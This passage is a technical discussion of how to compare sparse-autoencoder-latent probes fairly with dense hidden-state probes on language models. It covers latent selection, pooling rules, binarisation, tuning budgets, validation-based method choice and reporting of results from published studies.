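3. **Select.** For each latent i, compare its average value in the two classes:

 d_i = |(1/n₁) Σ over positive texts of z_ji − (1/n₀) Σ over negative texts of z_ji|

Here z_ji is the pooled value of latent i in text j, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative training texts. The probe is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained on the pooled values of the k latents with the largest d_i.

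Pooling comes before selection because the class averages used to select latents depend on the pooling method. Suppose a latent fires on the greeting at the top of spam emails. Its last-token value is zero in both classes, so d_i is zero, but its maximum over the text differs a lot between the classes. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing always take the maximum over tokens before selecting latents.

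The selection step scores each latent separately, so it can select two latents that fire on exactly the same texts, although the second adds nothing. The L1 penalty can then set one of the two weights to zero. The choice of penalty may not affect performance much, since Tillman and Mossing saw no difference between L1 and L2, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the weights. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that L1 coefficients are biased and sensitive to the number of latents in the regression, so it ranks each latent by its median position across several fits.

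### Why selection must use training data only

Selecting latents uses the labels, so it is part of training even though it fits no weights. Selecting them on the test texts can inflate a probe's score more than one might expect.

Suppose 100 texts are given random labels, 50 in each class, and each of an SAE's 16,384 latents fires on half of the texts, independently of the labels and of the other latents. The gap between a latent's firing rates in the two classes has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest of the 16,384 gaps will be about 0.4, as when a latent fires on 70% of positives and 30% of negatives. On these texts, that latent alone has an AUC of 0.70, and a simple vote among the 16 latents with the largest gaps has an AUC of about 0.98. On new texts, both would have an AUC of 0.5.

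Selecting latents on all 100 texts before splitting the texts into training and test sets will give a test AUC far above 0.5, even though the labels are noise. The effect is usually smaller with real latents, because they are correlated and many fire rarely, but it grows with the width of the SAE. It also inflates only the SAE probe's score, because an ordinary dense probe has no selection step. With cross-validation, the selection has to be repeated in every fold, using only that fold's training texts.

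### The scale problem

A latent's difference in class means depends on how strongly it fires as well as how well it separates the classes. The table compares two invented latents, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative texts.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Value when it fires | 10 | 0.5 |
| Fires on positives | 60% | 95% |
| Fires on negatives | 50% | 5% |
| Difference in class means | 1.0 | 0.45 |
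| AUC on its own | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Difference in means after z-scoring | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.007 bits | 0.71 bits |

With k = 1, the selection rule keeps A, which is barely better than guessing, and drops B, which is nearly a complete classifier.

The last two rows show two ways to remove the effect of scale. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* subtracts each latent's average and divides by its standard deviation (z-scoring) before taking the difference in class means. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects latents by the mutual information between the label and whether the latent fires, which ignores the size of the activation. Both rules put B far ahead of A.

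Z-scores favor rare latents when labels are scarce. With five positive and five negative texts, a latent that fires on a single positive text gets a difference of 0.67, more than three times A's, and a wide SAE has many such latents. The causal-effect study filters out noisy latents before ranking the rest. Mutual information with firing can miss useful common latents in long texts. A common latent will fire somewhere in almost every 1,000-token text, so whether it fired carries almost no information about the label, even if its strength is informative.

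Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge the scale problem in their own probes. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues found a normalised rule better for k below 32 and the plain rule sufficient for larger k, so they kept the plain rule with k = 1,024. This second-hand account doesn't give the size of the gain, but the pattern makes sense. A can displace B when only a few latents are selected, whereas a selection of a thousand probably includes both, and fitting the regression can then determine which is useful.

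The regression also has a scale problem. Adding 4 to a text's score takes a weight of 0.4 on A but a weight of 8 on B. The L1 penalty is proportional to the size of the weight, so it is 20 times larger for B. Standardising the selected latents before fitting removes this disadvantage, and a weak penalty reduces it.

### Width, L0 and k

Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with values of k spaced evenly on a log scale. They used up to 1,024 training texts per dataset and averaged the test AUC over all 113 datasets.

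Higher L0 helped. In their results for last-token latents with k = 128, AUC averaged over 46 datasets was 0.908 for an SAE with an L0 of 68 and 0.919 for one with an L0 of 408. With the higher L0, AUC rose on 31 datasets and fell on 5. Some gains were large, such as from 0.880 to 0.938 on multiple-choice arithmetic.

This is probably because an SAE that can use more latents per token discards less of the hidden state. When the SAE can use only a few, weak signals that matter for the label but barely affect reconstruction are among the first to be lost. This somewhat weakens the case for SAE probes, because sparsity was supposed to make latents a good input.

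A larger k also helped. With one SAE of width 131,000, Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly doubled k from 1 to 512, and the AUC increased at nearly every step on almost all datasets. On a few datasets it jumped suddenly at some k, possibly because a decisive latent had just been selected, but on most it rose fairly smoothly. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, the gains taper off around k = 512, which is why they chose 1,024.

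The smooth rise counts against the idea that a handful of latents contains the label. One explanation is that the SAE splits a concept into many latents. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the paper, suggested another, that some labels may combine many basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then do badly with a small k, while a dense probe can combine any number of directions. Either way, an SAE probe with k = 16 tests a stricter hypothesis than one with k = 512, and a poor result at 16 does not rule out a good one at 512.

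Averaged over everything else, narrower SAEs did slightly better, but width had almost no effect. In an earlier blog post by two of the paper's authors, who sign as Subhash and Josh, the widest SAE, with a million latents and an L0 of 193, was clearly the best. They attributed this to its lower reconstruction error, but were a little surprised because they expected wide SAEs to suffer more from feature splitting. The post counted how often each SAE beat the dense baselines over a range of training set sizes, whereas the paper averaged the AUC with plenty of data, so an SAE could do best in the first analysis without doing best in the second.

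The effects of width and L0 are also hard to separate, because published SAEs often differ in both. Of the two SAEs that Tyagi and Heimersheim tried on Gemma-2-9b, the wider one had the lower L0 and did worse. This could reflect a small penalty for width, a benefit from higher L0, or both.

For their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used the SAE with the largest L0 at each of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and a million). They chose k = 16 for interpretability and because it may reduce overfitting, and k = 128 for performance. They acknowledge that choosing k and the SAEs by test AUC leaked a little test data. If anything, the leak favors the SAE probes, so it can't explain why they underperformed. The choice of k = 128 is a more serious limitation, because performance in their sweep was still rising at that point.

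When they repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, they used a single SAE with an L0 of 55. Judging by the Gemma results, that is low for probing, so the Llama experiments are a weaker test of SAE probes than the original Gemma ones.

Advice about SAEs for general use may not carry over to probing. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite, suggests that a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 to 150 may do well across a range of tasks. Some of those tasks measure absorption and how cleanly one can remove a concept, and a probe doesn't need an SAE that does well on them.

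### Eight SAE architectures

Better SAEs could make better probes, and SAE designs changed quickly between October 2023 and December 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight from that period on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, all with a width of about 16,000. They were two versions of the ReLU SAE, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka.

Each sparse autoencoder architecture came in several versions with different L0. The test AUC of a k = 16 probe was averaged over the datasets for each version, and the best version of each architecture was used for the comparison because results at a single L0 were noisy. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the scatter between architectures was considerably larger than the improvement. Newer architectures also did slightly better with few labels, skewed classes and noisy labels,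 again with a lot of variance.

With only eight architectures, the test could easily miss a small improvement. Still, the result makes it unlikely that an SAE probe underperforms a dense probe merely because its SAE is a year out of date. The *Takeaways* post concludes more broadly that newer designs reconstruct hidden states better at a given sparsity but aren't noticeably more useful for probing. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide for choosing an SAE for a probe.

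### Last token, sum, mean or maximum

As non-negative values on learned axes, latents suit the elementwise maximum better than hidden states do, but another rule may still work better.

Some evidence favors averaging latents over taking their maximum. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared mean and maximum pooling on 35 binary tasks, including sentiment, topic and programming language, and found the mean slightly better. The texts had at most 128 tokens, which limits how much a mean can dilute a local signal. *Latent Terms* (2026) uses pooled latents to search for documents and found that a sum over tokens slightly but consistently beat a maximum. It attributes this to the sum adding up repeated weak activations, while a maximum keeps only the strongest one. This argument also applies to classification, although that is a different task from search.

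A sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens, T, so the two contain the same information if all texts are equally long. Otherwise the sum also grows with length. A latent that averages 0.1 per token sums to 10 over 100 tokens and to 100 over 1,000. If positive texts tend to be longer, a probe on sums can use length as a shortcut and look better than it is.

Both mean and max pooling can also hurt performance. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on latents from the SAE with an L0 of 408. On true-or-false items about physical common sense, last-token latents had an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.656 for mean pooling and 0.790 for max pooling. For detecting happiness in tweets, last-token latents scored 0.759, mean pooling 0.813 and max pooling 0.853. We would expect this if the model has computed a statement's truth by the last token, while words throughout a tweet convey its emotion.

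Another variant pools the encoder's values before the rule f sets most of them to zero. Tillman and Mossing found that, with maximum pooling, this performed as well as using the latents themselves. At a single token the variant adds little, because the values are a linear function of the hidden state. A linear probe on them is therefore also a linear probe on the hidden state, with a different penalty and a restricted choice of directions.

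### Using every latent, and binarising

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, give the regression all the latents instead of selecting a subset. They sum each latent over the tokens, then binarise it to 1 if the sum is above 1 and to 0 otherwise. They found that binarising helped this probe.

They also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 largest latents on each token before summing. They call this token-level max pooling, although it doesn't take a maximum over tokens. It did better with 50 latents than with 20 and sometimes slightly beat the binarised sum of all latents. Binarising could make this method perform worse.

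Kantamneni and colleagues tested binarisation in their own setup and found that it hurt. They kept the threshold of 1 but changed much else.

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling before the threshold | Sum | Maximum |
| Latents in the regression | All, from about 16,000 to 131,000 | 128, by difference in class means |
| Penalty | L2 | L1 |
| Score | F1 | AUC |
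| Datasets | Mostly safety tasks, such as jailbreaks and toxicity | Random sample from a broad collection |
| Effect of binarising | Helped | Hurt |

Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so the cause of the conflict is unknown. The pooling rule is a plausible cause. Summed activations can range from a fraction for a latent that fires once to hundreds for one that fires on every token of a long text. A regression with one penalty for all weights favours latents with large values, and binarising removes that advantage by putting every latent on the same scale. Maxima vary much less than sums, so binarising them should help less.

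Selecting latents by the difference in class means probably makes binarising more harmful, because it favors latents with large values, and many of these may exceed 1 in nearly every text. For example, a latent that peaks at about 30 in positive texts and 12 in negative ones separates the classes well by its maximum, but after binarising it equals 1 in both. A regression on all latents can still use thousands of others, whereas one on 128 selected latents may not have enough useful ones left. Weak latents can instead equal 0 in every text. Latent B from the scale example fires at 0.5, so its maximum never passes the threshold, although its sum would if it fired on three tokens.

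The effect of binarizing the latents also depends on the metric. AUC depends on the full ranking of texts, and binary inputs discard differences in activation strength that help to rank them. F1 depends only on which side of a cut-off each text falls, so binarizing may lower it less.

A threshold of 1 also has no special meaning. Latents have different scales, and under sum pooling the same threshold is stricter for short texts than for long ones. A latent that averages 0.06 per token exceeds the threshold in a text of 20 tokens but not in one of 10. Setting a separate threshold for each latent on the training texts would test binarisation more fairly than either study did.

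Using every latent gives up the advantage of having few weights to fit. With 131,000 latents, the regression has far more weights than a dense probe, and only the penalty and the many zeros limit overfitting. Gallifant and colleagues show that this can still work on their tasks. However, good performance from such a probe does little to show whether a few latents match the concept.

### Giving the SAE probe its best chance

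Using a large L0 probably improves a last-token SAE probe more than any other single change, followed by using a large k. With several hundred labels or more, 512 or 1,024 is a sensible starting point for k, and smaller values can be compared on validation data. If k is below about 32, latents should be selected by z-scores or another rule that ignores scale. Width and architecture need little tuning. Trying one narrow and one wide SAE, each with the highest L0 available, captures most of the possible gain.

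Probes with last-token, mean and max pooling are all worth training, since each can outperform the others by a wide margin on some datasets. Binarising is easy to add as an option for sums over all latents, but there is no good reason to apply it to the maxima of a few selected latents.

The layer may also matter. Kantamneni and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on layer 20 because their dense baselines did best there. The commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that a layer can suit dense probes without representing the concept in a few latents. Someone replied, agreeing that this favors dense probes somewhat but doubting that it makes a big difference. Gallifant and colleagues usually got their best scores from middle layers. Choosing the SAE probe's layer separately would show whether this matters on a given dataset.

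Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state and found that they performed significantly worse than probes on the hidden state itself when the test data differed from the training data. This suggests that the SAE discards information the label depends on, which no choice of k or pooling can recover. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data, which was closer to their task, closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and dense ones. Such fine-tuning is reasonable to try when text close to the task is available, provided the comparison counts that text as an extra resource.

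## Giving each method the same tuning and choosing the winner

Even when both kinds of probe have suitable pooling rules, the result can depend on which one got more tuning and which data was used to choose the winner. These effects can be as large as the differences people want to measure, which are often only 0.01 or 0.02 AUC.

### Crossing representation with pooling

A crossed design trains a probe for every combination of the choices under comparison. Two representations and four pooling rules give eight:

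| | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | w·x_T | w·x̄ | max over t of w·x_t | softmax(Xq)·(Xv) |
| Latents | w·z_T | w·z̄ | w·m, where m_i = max over t of z_ti | softmax(Xq)·(Zₖv) |

z_t holds the selected latents at token t, and Zₖ stacks them with one row per token. Adding a second classifier, such as a small neural network, doubles the number of combinations to 16. Every combination uses the same language model, layer, data split and number of tuning trials.

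Probes in the same row differ only in pooling, and those in the same column differ only in representation. The exception is the "Maximum" column, where each row uses the version of the maximum that suits its representation. If the aim is to isolate the effect of the representation, latents should also be tested with the maximum of token scores.

The design also shows whether pooling helps one representation more than the other:

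[AUC(SAE, pooled) − AUC(SAE, last)] − [AUC(dense, pooled) − AUC(dense, last)].

A value near zero means that pooling helps both about equally.

Learned weights on latents are the easiest combination to forget. Kantamneni et al. and Tyagi and Heimersheim both trained attention probes only on hidden states. If such a probe beats max-pooled latents, the win could come from the hidden states or from the learned weights. When the probe pools latents, the query q can be applied either to the latents or, as in the table, to the hidden states, which makes the probe a hybrid of the two representations.

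Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a matched study of this kind. They would fix the model, layer, dataset split, label budget and tuning budget, and vary the pooling, the selection of latents, the size of the classifier and whether the representation was adapted to the task. They recommend this because Gallifant and colleagues disagree with Kantamneni and colleagues about SAE classifiers, and their studies differ in too many ways to tell why.

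Varying everything at once takes a lot of compute, and each extra combination makes it more likely that the winner scored best by luck. Bajwa and Poesio limited their crossed design to two ways of fitting a direction and three pooling rules on one model. They trained five of the six combinations, because a plain difference of class means cannot learn token weights.

The classifiers should match too. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five on the dense side: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. They used only logistic regression on the SAE side. This is reasonable for testing whether SAE probes add anything to existing methods, but less suitable for comparing the representations. The extra classifiers probably didn't matter much, since logistic regression was the dense method that most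 often had the highest test AUC.

### Which layer to hold fixed

The best layer for a dense probe may have no good SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from steering, where researchers change a model's output by adding a vector to its hidden states. On CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for controlling the language a model answers in, a vector computed from hidden states scored 84.5 at layer 20, and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3 at layer 25. SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers. The survey therefore attributes the gap to the whole selected pipeline rather than to the latents.

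Tyagi and Heimersheim had a similar problem with the Qwen3 models, for which they found no public SAEs. They instead used transcoders, sparse networks that predict a model component's output from its input. They found no transcoder for the 32-billion-parameter model, so their results for it cover only the other probes.

One solution is to list the layers that have SAEs of similar width and L0, and use validation data to choose each probe's layer from that list. The best dense probe from any layer can then go in a separate row. Suppose the AUCs are 0.89 for the SAE probe, 0.88 for the dense probe on the listed layers and 0.91 for the dense probe on any layer. Reporting both dense results shows that the SAE probe is slightly better on the listed layers, but that someone who needs a classifier today should use the dense probe with the 0.91 AUC.

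### The quiver of arrows

After training the probes, we need a rule for picking one from each side. Kantamneni and colleagues call their rule the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method and the quiver is the set of methods available to a practitioner.

Let V(p) be the validation AUC of method p after tuning and T(p) its test AUC. For a set of methods P,

p*(P) = the method in P with the highest V(p), and Q(P) = T(p*(P)).

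If B is the set of dense methods and S the set of SAE probes, then the value of adding SAE probes is

Δ = Q(B ∪ S) − Q(B).

Here is an invented example:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, last token | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Dense, attention | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| SAE, k = 16 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SAE, k = 128 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Without SAE probes, the practitioner picks the attention probe and gets a test AUC of 0.87. With them, the practitioner picks the SAE probe with k = 128 and gets 0.85, so Δ = −0.02. Comparing the highest test AUC on each side would instead favor the SAE probes, 0.88 to 0.87. But the practitioner would not have picked the k = 16 probe, which scored 0.88, because it ranked last on the validation data.

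This is why the quiver is set up to match a practitioner's situation. Someone building a spam filter has to choose it using the emails they have already labelled, before tomorrow's emails arrive. The test set stands in for tomorrow's emails, so it can only be used to evaluate the filter after it has been chosen.

Subhash and Josh report that this changed one of their own results. When they compared the maximum over test AUCs, SAE probes at first appeared to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose the method by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline was better, and concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance. SAE probes may also have been better on some of those datasets, but the validation data was too noisy to show it. A fresh test set could distinguish the two explanations, but a practitioner would not benefit in either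 case.

With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. On the other 99 datasets, the same probe was chosen with or without SAE probes, so Δ is exactly zero. The average change on the 14 datasets is therefore about eight times the overall average, and both are worth reporting.

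Δ measures what SAE probes add to a toolkit, which isn't the same as how good the latents are. If an SAE probe matched the best dense probe on every dataset, Δ would be zero, even though the latents would have proved just as good an input. To compare the representations, we can choose one probe from each side on validation data and subtract their test AUCs:

T(p*(S)) − T(p*(B)).

The quiver also needs validation data that resembles the test data. The two no longer matched when Kantamneni and colleagues flipped training labels or shifted the test texts, so in those experiments they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead.

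### Why the best of many candidates looks too good

Suppose a validation set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and a probe's true AUC is 0.85. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, the standard error of the validation AUC is about 0.027. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation sets of about this size for their larger datasets, holding out 20% of 1,024 training texts, or about 205.

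Now suppose there are n candidates, all with a true AUC of 0.85 and with independent errors. The highest of n standard normal values is 1.54 on average for n = 10 and 2.71 for n = 180. Multiplying by 0.027 shows how much too high the best candidate looks:

- best of 10: about 0.04 too high, or 0.89
- best of 180: about 0.07 too high, or 0.92

An SAE probe can easily have 180 candidates, from three SAEs, six values of k and ten penalty strengths. A dense logistic regression with the same ten penalty strengths has only 10 candidates. If all 190 are equally good, an SAE candidate will have the highest validation AUC 95% of the time. Choosing it doesn't lower the expected test AUC, which is 0.85 for every candidate.

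It does harm if the SAE probes are worse. In the next table, the dense candidates still have a true AUC of 0.85, and the SAE candidates all have the same true AUC, either 0.83 or 0.87.

| | 10 dense, 10 SAE | 10 dense, 180 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probe wins validation when it is 0.02 worse | 18% | 73% |
| SAE probe wins validation when it is 0.02 better | 82% | 99% |
| Average Δ if each case holds on half of the datasets | +0.006 | +0.003 |

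Choosing the better method on every dataset would give an average Δ of +0.010. Validation noise reduces this gain even when both sides have the same number of candidates. With 180 SAE candidates it reduces the gain further, because an SAE probe is then chosen on most of the datasets where it is the worse option. Adding more SAE probes can therefore make them look less useful in the quiver, even though it makes them look better on validation data.

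Comparing the best test AUC from each family reverses the bias. The SAE family is larger, so it has more chances to score high by luck, and its probes look better than they are.

In practice, candidates' scores are correlated because they come from the same texts and many candidates differ only in their penalty. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the best score is about 0.013 too high with 10 candidates and about 0.023 too high with 180. Scores for ten penalty strengths on the same inputs may be even more correlated, so they act like far fewer than ten independent candidates.

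Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes to the quiver can put SAEs at a disadvantage. However, they had similar numbers of candidates of each kind: 60 SAE candidates (three SAEs, two values of k and ten penalty strengths) and 50 dense ones (five classifiers with ten settings each). The dense classifiers are also more varied, so they may well have had just as many chances to score well by luck. The paper also compares the best SAE probe and the best baseline directly, without the quiver, and the SAE probes still do worse. Selection bias is therefore unlikely to explain the negative result.

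The simplest precaution is to keep the two families about the same size. Earlier studies can narrow the choice of SAE and k beforehand, and repeated cross-validation reduces the noise that causes the problem.

### Equal trials don't mean equal training

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single optimum, so two people who use the same data and the same C will get the same probe if the solver converges. With an L1 penalty there can be several equally good optima, for example when two latents are identical, but they all give the same predictions on the training texts. C is the only setting to tune, and ten values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, the range Kantamneni and colleagues used, cover it reasonably well.

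Ten trials cover a much smaller share of the options when a method has many settings. XGBoost had eight settings to tune in the same study, and its ten trials were random draws from a grid. Ten random draws have only a 65% chance of including at least one of the best 10% of combinations. Plotting test AUC against the number of trials, with the model at each point chosen on validation data, shows whether a method is still improving at the end of its budget. If it is, the comparison partly measures the tuning budget.

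An attention probe needs tuning in more ways, because the vectors q and v depend on each other during training. Its loss can have several local optima, and the result depends on the learning rate, the starting point and when training stops. Tyagi and Heimersheim used these settings for their main results and their tuning experiments:

| Probe | Fixed settings for the main results | Settings tried when tuning |
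|---|---|---|
| Dense logistic regression | C = 1, at most 1,000 iterations | 8 values of C |
| SAE probe | C = 1, k = 1,024, at most 1,500 iterations | 8 values of C |
| Attention probe | Learning rate 0.0005, no weight decay, at most 100 epochs with early stopping | 6 learning rates and 5 weight decays |

The attention probe's grid has 30 combinations, and the others have eight each. The larger grid gives the attention probe's family more chances to score well on validation data by luck, but with only eight trials the probe might end up with a bad learning rate. The number of trials doesn't have to match exactly, as long as each method gets enough that its score stops improving and the paper reports the number.

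If early stopping uses held-out texts, their labels also count toward the label budget. The dense logistic regression should then get the same labeled texts, either to choose C or as extra training data.

Bajwa and Poesio trained each attention probe from three random seeds and averaged the scores, following McKenzie and colleagues. This is fair if the averaging is part of the method and the compute budget includes all three probes. Reporting only the best seed's test score is unfair. Choosing the best seed on validation data is legitimate, but it triples the number of candidates.

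Seeds can also determine how the data is split. Tyagi and Heimersheim used five or ten seeds, depending on the model, to reshuffle the dataset splits. Reshuffling affects every probe, whereas random starting points affect only the attention probe. Reporting the two kinds of variation separately shows whether an unstable result comes from the sample of texts or from the optimiser.

Research effort is harder to count than trials. Subhash and Josh report that SAE results repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a strong baseline. A note on their earlier post calls the later results "substantially more negative". It is right to strengthen a weak baseline, but a group that keeps improving one method until the result changes has tuned that method more. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that baselines deserve as much effort as SAE probes, and the reverse also holds. Researchers can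 redesign both methods as often as they like on development datasets, if the final comparison uses datasets that nobody has looked at.

### Validation with very few texts

When labels are scarce, the validation data may be unable to distinguish the methods at all. Kantamneni and colleagues changed their procedure with the number of labelled texts n:

| Labelled texts | How they chose settings |
|---|---|
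| 3 or fewer | Highest AUC on the training texts themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Hold out two texts at a time and train on the rest |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | 80% for training, 20% for validation |

With three texts, almost any probe ranks the training data perfectly, so the first rule chooses almost at random. With 12 texts, six from each class, there are 66 ways to hold out two. Only 36 hold out one text from each class, so AUC is undefined for the other 30. With 24 texts, each of the six folds has four texts. If two texts in each fold are positive, each fold has only four positive-negative pairs to rank, so the average AUC over the folds can take at most 25 values when no scores tie.

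Ties are therefore common. In the experiments with few labels, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes, preferring the narrowest SAE and then the largest k. This rule selected SAE probes from the quiver most often when there was the least evidence for them. Breaking ties in favour of dense probes would have made Δ zero on all the tied datasets, however good the SAE probes were.

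A neutral alternative is to average the test AUCs of all the tied methods, which gives the expected result of choosing one at random. If one dense and three SAE probes tie, averaging within each side first is better, because otherwise the SAE side gets three times the weight. Cross-entropy on the validation texts can also break ties, but it depends on a probe's confidence as well as its ranking of the texts.

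Tyagi and Heimersheim tuned their settings by cross-validation only in additional experiments, where the number of positives they report excludes any used only for tuning. A probe listed with three positives may have been tuned on many more. They present this tuning as a stand-in for an expert who studies the few available examples and picks good settings by hand. Their counts are therefore not comparable with those from a study that includes the labels used for tuning.

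### What to report

The most useful result is the difference between the two probes on each dataset, averaged over datasets and reported with an interval. AUC varies far more between datasets, because some are harder than others, than between good probes on the same dataset. Taking differences removes the variation due to dataset difficulty. Suppose AUCs across 113 datasets have a standard deviation of 0.12, but the difference between two probes has a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.002. Treating the two sets of AUCs as unrelated samples would give 0.016, which is large enough to hide a real difference of 0.01.

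This calculation assumes that the datasets are independent, but many come in groups. Of the 113 datasets, 21 are about particular phrases, such as "living room" or "credit card", and three ask which New York borough a place is in. Resampling whole groups of datasets will give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

To compare two probes on a single dataset, we can resample the test texts many times, compute both AUCs on each resample and take the difference. Separate intervals for the two AUCs are less informative, because they can overlap even when one probe is reliably better. Bajwa and Poesio report 95% bootstrap intervals for each AUC. One of their deception test sets has only 54 texts, which would give an AUC of 0.70 a standard error of about 0.07 if the texts were independent. But the texts are honest and deceptive versions of 27 scenarios, so we should resample whole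 scenarios. Bajwa and Poesio added a second set of 742 texts because this one was small.

The win rate is easy to understand but needs more care. On the "living room" dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues report an AUC of 1.000 for both a dense and an SAE last-token probe. This should count as a tie, as should any difference below a margin set in advance, such as 0.005. The win rate also does not reflect the size of the wins. An SAE probe that wins on 40 datasets by 0.001 and loses on 10 by 0.05 has a win rate of 80%, but its average AUC is 0.009 lower.

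Win rates also depend on the number of competitors. By chance, an SAE probe wins half the time against one equally good dense probe, but only a third of the time against two. Adding a second dense method can therefore lower the SAE win rate even if the new method is no better than the first. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of pooled probes by using validation data to choose one dense probe per dataset.

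Results for a probe that will serve as an alarm should include recall at a low false-positive rate, because this recall can fall even when AUC rises. When Tyagi and Heimersheim added many negative examples to a small number of positives, average AUC on a shifted set of text messages rose by 0.012 while recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.031. Measuring this recall also takes many more negatives than measuring AUC. With 200 negatives, the second-highest negative score sets the 1% threshold, and the true false-positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. Several thousand negatives make the threshold much more stable, and they are usually easy to collect, unlike positives.

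## Results when both sides may pool over tokens

In Anthropic's October 2024 note, probes on pooled sparse autoencoder latents slightly outperformed probes on pooled hidden states. In a larger experiment four months later, most of the apparent advantage of pooled latents came from using a weak pooling method on the hidden states.

### Maxima for both inputs

In the note, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one they call "human". They took hidden states from the middle layer of an 18-layer model and, in a second run, from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had an SAE with a million latents. All the main classifiers were logistic regressions, with an L1 penalty for latents and an L2 penalty for hidden states, and they chose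 the penalty strength using held-out synthetic prompts.

SAE and dense probes were each tested on the final token of each input and on the elementwise maximum over all its tokens. This gave four combinations of representation and pooling, so the max-pooled SAE probe could be compared with a max-pooled dense probe.

On the synthetic test sets, max-pooling over tokens considerably improved probes on both latents and hidden states, and max-pooled latents did as well as max-pooled hidden states or slightly better. On the "human" set, the last token worked better than max-pooling on the smaller model, and hidden states did slightly better than latents on Sonnet. Most of these results appear only as bar charts. The only gap reported in numbers is on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where latents had an AUC of 0.96 and hidden states 0.90. The SAE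 that produced those latents was trained on a mix with 90% biology data, which the dense probe did not benefit from.

Bricken's team suspected that max pooling overfits to synthetic prompts. Max pooling leaves about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as using only the last token, so the regression has more chances to fit quirks of the training data. They did not test this explanation.

To test what the latents leave out, they trained a classifier on the SAE's residual, the part of each hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and gave its predicted probability to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap where latents had done worse than hidden states. But a classifier on the residual alone did about as well as one on the latents or the hidden states, so the residual must contain much of the same information as the latents. They guess that the L1 penalty in SAE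 training shrinks the latents and leaves part of each in the residual.

These results come from a single classification task, and Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They advised that hidden states are a strong baseline and may be preferable when performance matters most. The dense baseline also used elementwise max pooling, which suits hidden states poorly. They suggested that attention-based pooling might improve probes on both hidden states and autoencoder features.

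### From 2.2% to 19.6% to 8.7%

Kantamneni and colleagues tried that suggestion on dense probes to find out why their results were more negative than Anthropic's. One possible explanation was that Anthropic's single dataset happened to suit SAE probes, but they could not check this without access to it. The other was that the dense baseline had been too weak.

The comparison used a random sample of the study's datasets. The SAE probes used latents from Gemma-2-9B, pooled by mean and by maximum, with k = 128. The dense probes were attention probes. The measure was how often the SAE probes outperformed them.

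| SAE side | Dense side | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

In the last row, each side uses either the last token or pooling, whichever did better on validation data. The middle row shows the comparison people tend to run, which makes pooled latents look nine times as successful as last-token latents.

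The paper gives the sample size as 60 datasets, but its results table has 46 rows. The win rates must be out of 46, because one, nine and four wins out of 46 round to 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7%, whereas no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 19.6%. The paper does not explain why the table omits the other 14 datasets.

Even with 46 datasets, the counts match only if very small leads are treated as ties. Pooled latents have a higher AUC than the last-token dense probe on 11 datasets, but on two the lead is 0.005 or less. The next table applies that margin to all three comparisons, using the SAE with an L0 of 408. The last row uses the higher test AUC on each side because the paper does not list validation scores.

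| Comparison | SAE better | Within 0.005 | Dense better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token against last token | 1 | 19 | 26 |
| Maximum against last token | 9 | 20 | 17 |
| Better of two against better of two | 4 | 26 | 16 |

The SAE side won on 8.7% of the datasets, but more than half were ties. Many of the datasets are too easy to separate any two reasonable methods: the last-token dense probe has an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46. On the other 25, the SAE side won eight times (32%) against the last-token baseline and four times (16%) against the better of last token and attention. Including attention in the baseline still halves the win rate, but SAE probes look better than the 8.7% figure suggests.

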